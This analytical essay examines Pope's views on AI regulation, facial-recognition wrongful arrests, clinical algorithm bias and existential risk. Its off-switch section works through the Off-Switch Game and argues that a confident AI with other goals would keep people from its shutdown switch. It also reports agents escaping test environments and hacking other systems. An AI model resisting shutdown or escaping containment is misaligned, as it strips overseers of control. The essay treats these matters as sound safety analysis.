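Pope also told Techopedia that riskier AI systems should get more safety testing. A program that recommends medical procedures needs more testing than one that recommends films, and a self-driving car should meet the ordinary safety rules for cars as well as extra ones for detecting cyclists and pedestrians. She wanted shared benchmarks for measuring AI's performance, and a certification framework so that customers would know when a product had met minimum standards. She did not say who should issue the certificates or whether they should be compulsory.

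If they were compulsory, existing law would not be enough, and the result might look a lot like the EU's AI Act. The Act, for example, classes recruitment software as high-risk and requires a compliance assessment followed by continued monitoring.

The monitoring matters because a certificate applies to the version tested. In the résumé study, OpenAI's models went from favoring white names by 2.1 points to favoring Black names by 0.6 points, and then to no significant gap, in under three years. An employer could not have used a certificate for the first model to judge bias in the second.

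### From making policy to enforcing it

At GTC in March 2026, Pope predicted that the main change over the next twelve months would be a shift from policymaking to enforcement, according to Computerworld's *AI regulations are already out of date* (2026). She said the EU would enforce the AI Act that year, but that it was unclear what exactly it would enforce. She expected no US federal regulation soon, but more state rules and continued product liability lawsuits.

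Another panelist, the British lawyer William Dunning, was less confident that the rules would fit. He said lawmakers had not planned for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and that human oversight requirements would be hard to apply to them.

The following week, on March 26, the European Parliament voted to delay parts of the Act, a change that also needed approval from member governments in the Council. By contrast, since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models by fining their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Pope was therefore right about the direction of one part of the Act, and her doubts about what the EU would enforce were justified for other parts.

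By the time Pope spoke, US states had enacted more than 240 bills that mention AI, and Colorado, Texas and Illinois had AI laws with enforcement dates in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *In-House Counsel Must Rethink AI Playbook Before Regulators Do* (2026). An executive order from December 2025 aimed to override state AI laws, which made some of those dates less certain. Her forecast, which covers the twelve months to March 2027, was still fairly safe because the dates were set in the statutes.

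## Her argument about existential risk

When people in AI talk about existential risk, they usually mean human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Pope uses "existential threat" for harm that wrecks the life of a person or community now. She told Techopedia in early 2024 that people on the receiving end of biased AI would call that "the real existential threat". On Tech'ed Up, she also said that people could simply unplug a dangerous AI, and that a chatbot only predicts the next word. Searches found no later interview or article in which she revises these views.

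### Harm to people now

Pope's main example is a Detroit man whom police arrested in front of his wife and children after facial recognition software misidentified him. By her account, he then had stress problems and a heart attack and lost his job, so the technology had threatened his family's existence.

The arrest matches that of Robert Williams. On January 9, 2020, Detroit officers handcuffed him in his driveway while his wife and two small daughters watched, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023). They held him for about thirty hours on a charge of stealing watches, and prosecutors dropped the charge two weeks later. Williams was later diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder. But the complaint's section on the arrest's consequences mentions no heart attack, and he kept going to work.

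The lost job matches the case of Michael Oliver, whom police arrested on his way to work in July 2019 over a snatched phone. *Plaintiff's First Amended Complaint* (2021), from his lawsuit, attributes the loss of his job painting parts to the arrest and court dates. He then lost his home and car, according to CBS News' *Wrongful arrest exposes racial bias in facial recognition technology*. Pope may have combined the two men's stories, which are easy to confuse because the same detective handled both cases and, by the ACLU's account, requested Williams's warrant on the day of Oliver's arrest. The source of the heart attack claim is unclear.

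The correction hardly weakens her example, since what happened to Oliver was bad enough. The court papers do complicate her claim that the technology was to blame. In Williams's case, the software compared a blurry video still of the thief with a database of photographs and returned an expired driver's license photo of Williams as a possible match. The detective then had a six-photo lineup prepared that included Williams's current license photo. A security consultant picked Williams from the lineup, though she had not been in the store and had only watched the same video. Williams's lawyer, Phil Mayor, said in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) that the police had in effect "used a computer to create a rigged lineup". The software finds somebody who resembles the suspect, so a witness is likely to pick that person. More accurate software would make fewer mistakes, but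 the people it wrongly matched could look even more like the suspect.

Both lawsuits ended in settlements in 2024. Detroit paid Williams $300,000 (ABC News, *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*) without admitting liability (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement*, 2024). The city also agreed to stop making arrests based solely on facial recognition and to audit its old cases, and the court can enforce the deal for four years (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Williams v. City of Detroit*). Oliver received $110,000 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Oliver v. City of Detroit*).

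Detroit tightened its facial recognition rules in September 2019, but in 2023 its officers arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was heavily pregnant, for a carjacking by someone who was not visibly pregnant. Her arrest supports Pope's sense of urgency, because the problem was known and it happened again.

Her other two examples are less specific. She said that "maybe" a mortgage AI would treat a single mother unfairly because of biased training data, but she named no lender or applicant. She also mentioned an AI that treats Black kidney patients worse than white ones, but did not name the system.

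The best-known case that fits is an older clinical formula, which most people wouldn't call AI. Doctors estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood from a blood test and facts such as age and sex. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* explains that two widely used equations also raised the result for Black patients by a fixed factor. Some of these patients therefore looked healthier than they were. In the 2009 equation the factor was 1.159, so a Black patient whose score would otherwise have been 18 scored 20.9. A key threshold for a transplant referral is a score below 20. Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, followed 1,658 Black adults with kidney disease and found that they reached the threshold sooner when their scores were calculated without the factor.

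A formula without race was published in 2021, and the American transplant network required it from July 27, 2022 (*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*), well over a year before Pope's interview. An AI trained on older medical records could still learn the old delays, so her worry is reasonable, but she gave no example of this happening.

### Priorities and forecasts

Even three perfect examples would not show that the future risk is imaginary, because a wrongful arrest in 2020 is not evidence about what AI will be able to do in 2040. The claim that present harms matter more is about priorities, which is different from predicting that future risks are not real.

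The examples don't show which risk should take priority either. Someone who thinks AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone could agree with Pope about Detroit and still put extinction first, because a 1% chance of killing everyone amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. Pope's best answer is that nobody can verify the 1% estimate, whereas the arrests are documented with names and dates, and a court can order a remedy.

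A related complaint is that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Pope didn't quite say this, but a *Nature* editorial did, and *Big bang, low bar* is a reply to it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the idea in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms, or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which most participants found more concerning anyway.

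That is good evidence about individuals reading headlines. But funders and legislators have limited money and time, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result does not show how funding and regulatory attention are affected. The argument that talk of extinction diverts them also has gaps. One version holds that such talk increases investment in AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then caused the worry.

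*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI does now could make other existential risks worse. If so, some of the work Pope wants done would help with both current harms and existential risk.

Her emphasis does have a practical advantage. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and reported that concern about AI rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They argue that warnings of extinction have not moved the public to sustained action.

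### Unplugging it

Pope's only direct argument against the worry about existential risk is that "all you have to do is unplug the computer". She presented this as something she had never understood. Her chief executive, Jensen Huang, put his view more strongly, calling the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense" in Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026).

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied the question in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). In their model, a machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the machine off. The machine's objective is to satisfy the person's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are.

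Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Waiting for a well-informed person is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person blocks the action when it is bad.

So this machine does best by letting humans control the switch. A machine already certain that the action is good expects a value of 10 either way, so it gains nothing by waiting.

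Real people also make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong call with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting as long as e is below 40%. For a machine that is 95% sure, the same calculation gives a limit of 5%. The more certain the machine is, the more reliable the person has to be for waiting to be the better choice. If the machine is completely certain, it expects a better result from acting than from waiting for anyone who can make mistakes.

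Pope's remark therefore holds for a machine that shares its owner's aims and doubts its own judgment. A machine that confidently pursued some other goal would be more likely to achieve it if it kept people away from the off switch. It would only need to work out that it can't reach the goal while it is off, which doesn't require it to be conscious or hostile.

Switching off an AI system is also difficult in practice. A developer can switch off its own computers but not the copies that other people have downloaded. If hospitals and banks depend on a system, turning it off also does harm, so people will hesitate. Somebody also has to notice the problem in time. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, according to Reuters' December 2026 account of a Bloomberg report.

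The best reply on Pope's side is that hardware needs make it much harder for an AI to escape unnoticed than it looks in films. The strongest models need racks of expensive chips, many of them NVIDIA's, in data centers that have owners and large electricity bills, so someone would probably notice the cost of running a runaway copy. But this works only if companies keep track of their hardware and practice shutting systems down, which they wouldn't bother to do unless they took the risk seriously.

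NVIDIA takes some precautions. The 2025 risk assessment paper that Pope co-wrote assigns its highest risk level to agents that act without a user's approval. This is the closest thing to a revision of her 2024 remark, but a company paper with several authors is weak evidence of her own views.

### Predicting the next word

Pope also says that a chatbot is "not thinking" and that predicting the next word is "really all it's doing". She is right about how a chatbot writes and how its training begins. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. Training then adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the word that actually came next. To write, the model produces one word, adds it to the text and repeats.

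Training favors text that resembles what people write, and a made-up reference can closely resemble a real one. This helps explain errors like the nonexistent Washington Post article in Pope's defamation example.

Predicting the next word doesn't limit what the model computes between one word and the next, though. For example, the surest way to predict the name at the end of a detective story is to work out who did it. Developers also train chatbots by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a computer verifies as correct, and at that stage the model is no longer learning to predict anyone's text.

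Researchers can now observe some of what happens in between. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, examined a Claude model as it wrote rhyming couplets. Before starting one second line, the model already had "rabbit" active internally as a possible last word, and it wrote a line that ended with it. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". It wrote one word at a time but had planned ahead. "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" (October 2026), by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. That also suggests an orderly mechanism, though it doesn't show how well it reasons.

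Mathematics gives stronger evidence of that. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Claude helped to find it, according to Understanding AI's "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (November 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the software that checks such proofs, certified it as correct in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026). Alpöge described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", a remark that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026). Claude had no existing proof to copy, and it still produced its share of the work one piece of text at a time.

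Whether that counts as thinking depends on the definition. Pope treats "thinking" and "sentient" almost as one idea. The proof is good evidence that a model can solve a new problem in many steps, but it is no evidence that the model feels anything. Problem-solving matters more to the question of danger, because a program that can find a way into a bank's computers is dangerous whether or not it has feelings.

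### Human words for machines

Pope wants people to stop saying that chatbots "hallucinate", because humans hallucinate and a language model just creates incorrect information. This advice doesn't depend on her account of the mechanism, and she has a point. A hallucination is a false perception, and a chatbot that invents a court case hasn't misperceived anything.

She suggests thinking of AI as a toaster, with a dial to turn when the toast burns. The comparison helps counter fears of a *Terminator* scenario, but it makes AI seem easier to control than it is. The hiring models that went from favoring white names to favoring Black ones show that AI developers have no dial that adjusts bias as predictably as a toaster's adjusts browning.

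Pope and her host also argued that human-like language makes AI seem scarier and more sophisticated than it is. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such wording changes people's views. The researchers analyzed answers from 815 Americans, most of whom had read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems. Half of these articles used human-like wording, and the researchers had edited it out of the other half. Before and after, participants answered questions about losing control of AI, job losses, safety testing and responsibility for harm. The wording made little or no difference to their answers.

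A separate group read articles warning of catastrophe, and their views did shift, so the method could detect a change. They also began to describe AI in more human terms. This suggests that frightening content leads people to use human-like language more than such language frightens them. But the participants read for only one session, and years of hearing that chatbots "think" and "want" could have a larger effect.

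The advice is hard to follow. In the same interview, Pope herself worried about an AI that "doesn't understand" Swahili, and any replacement for "understand" would have been clumsier. The advice is most worth following when a human verb hides a human decision. "The AI refused the mortgage" leaves out the bank that chose to use the AI. According to the ACLU complaint, Detroit officers admitted that the computer had got it wrong, but this wording leaves out the detective who arranged the lineup.
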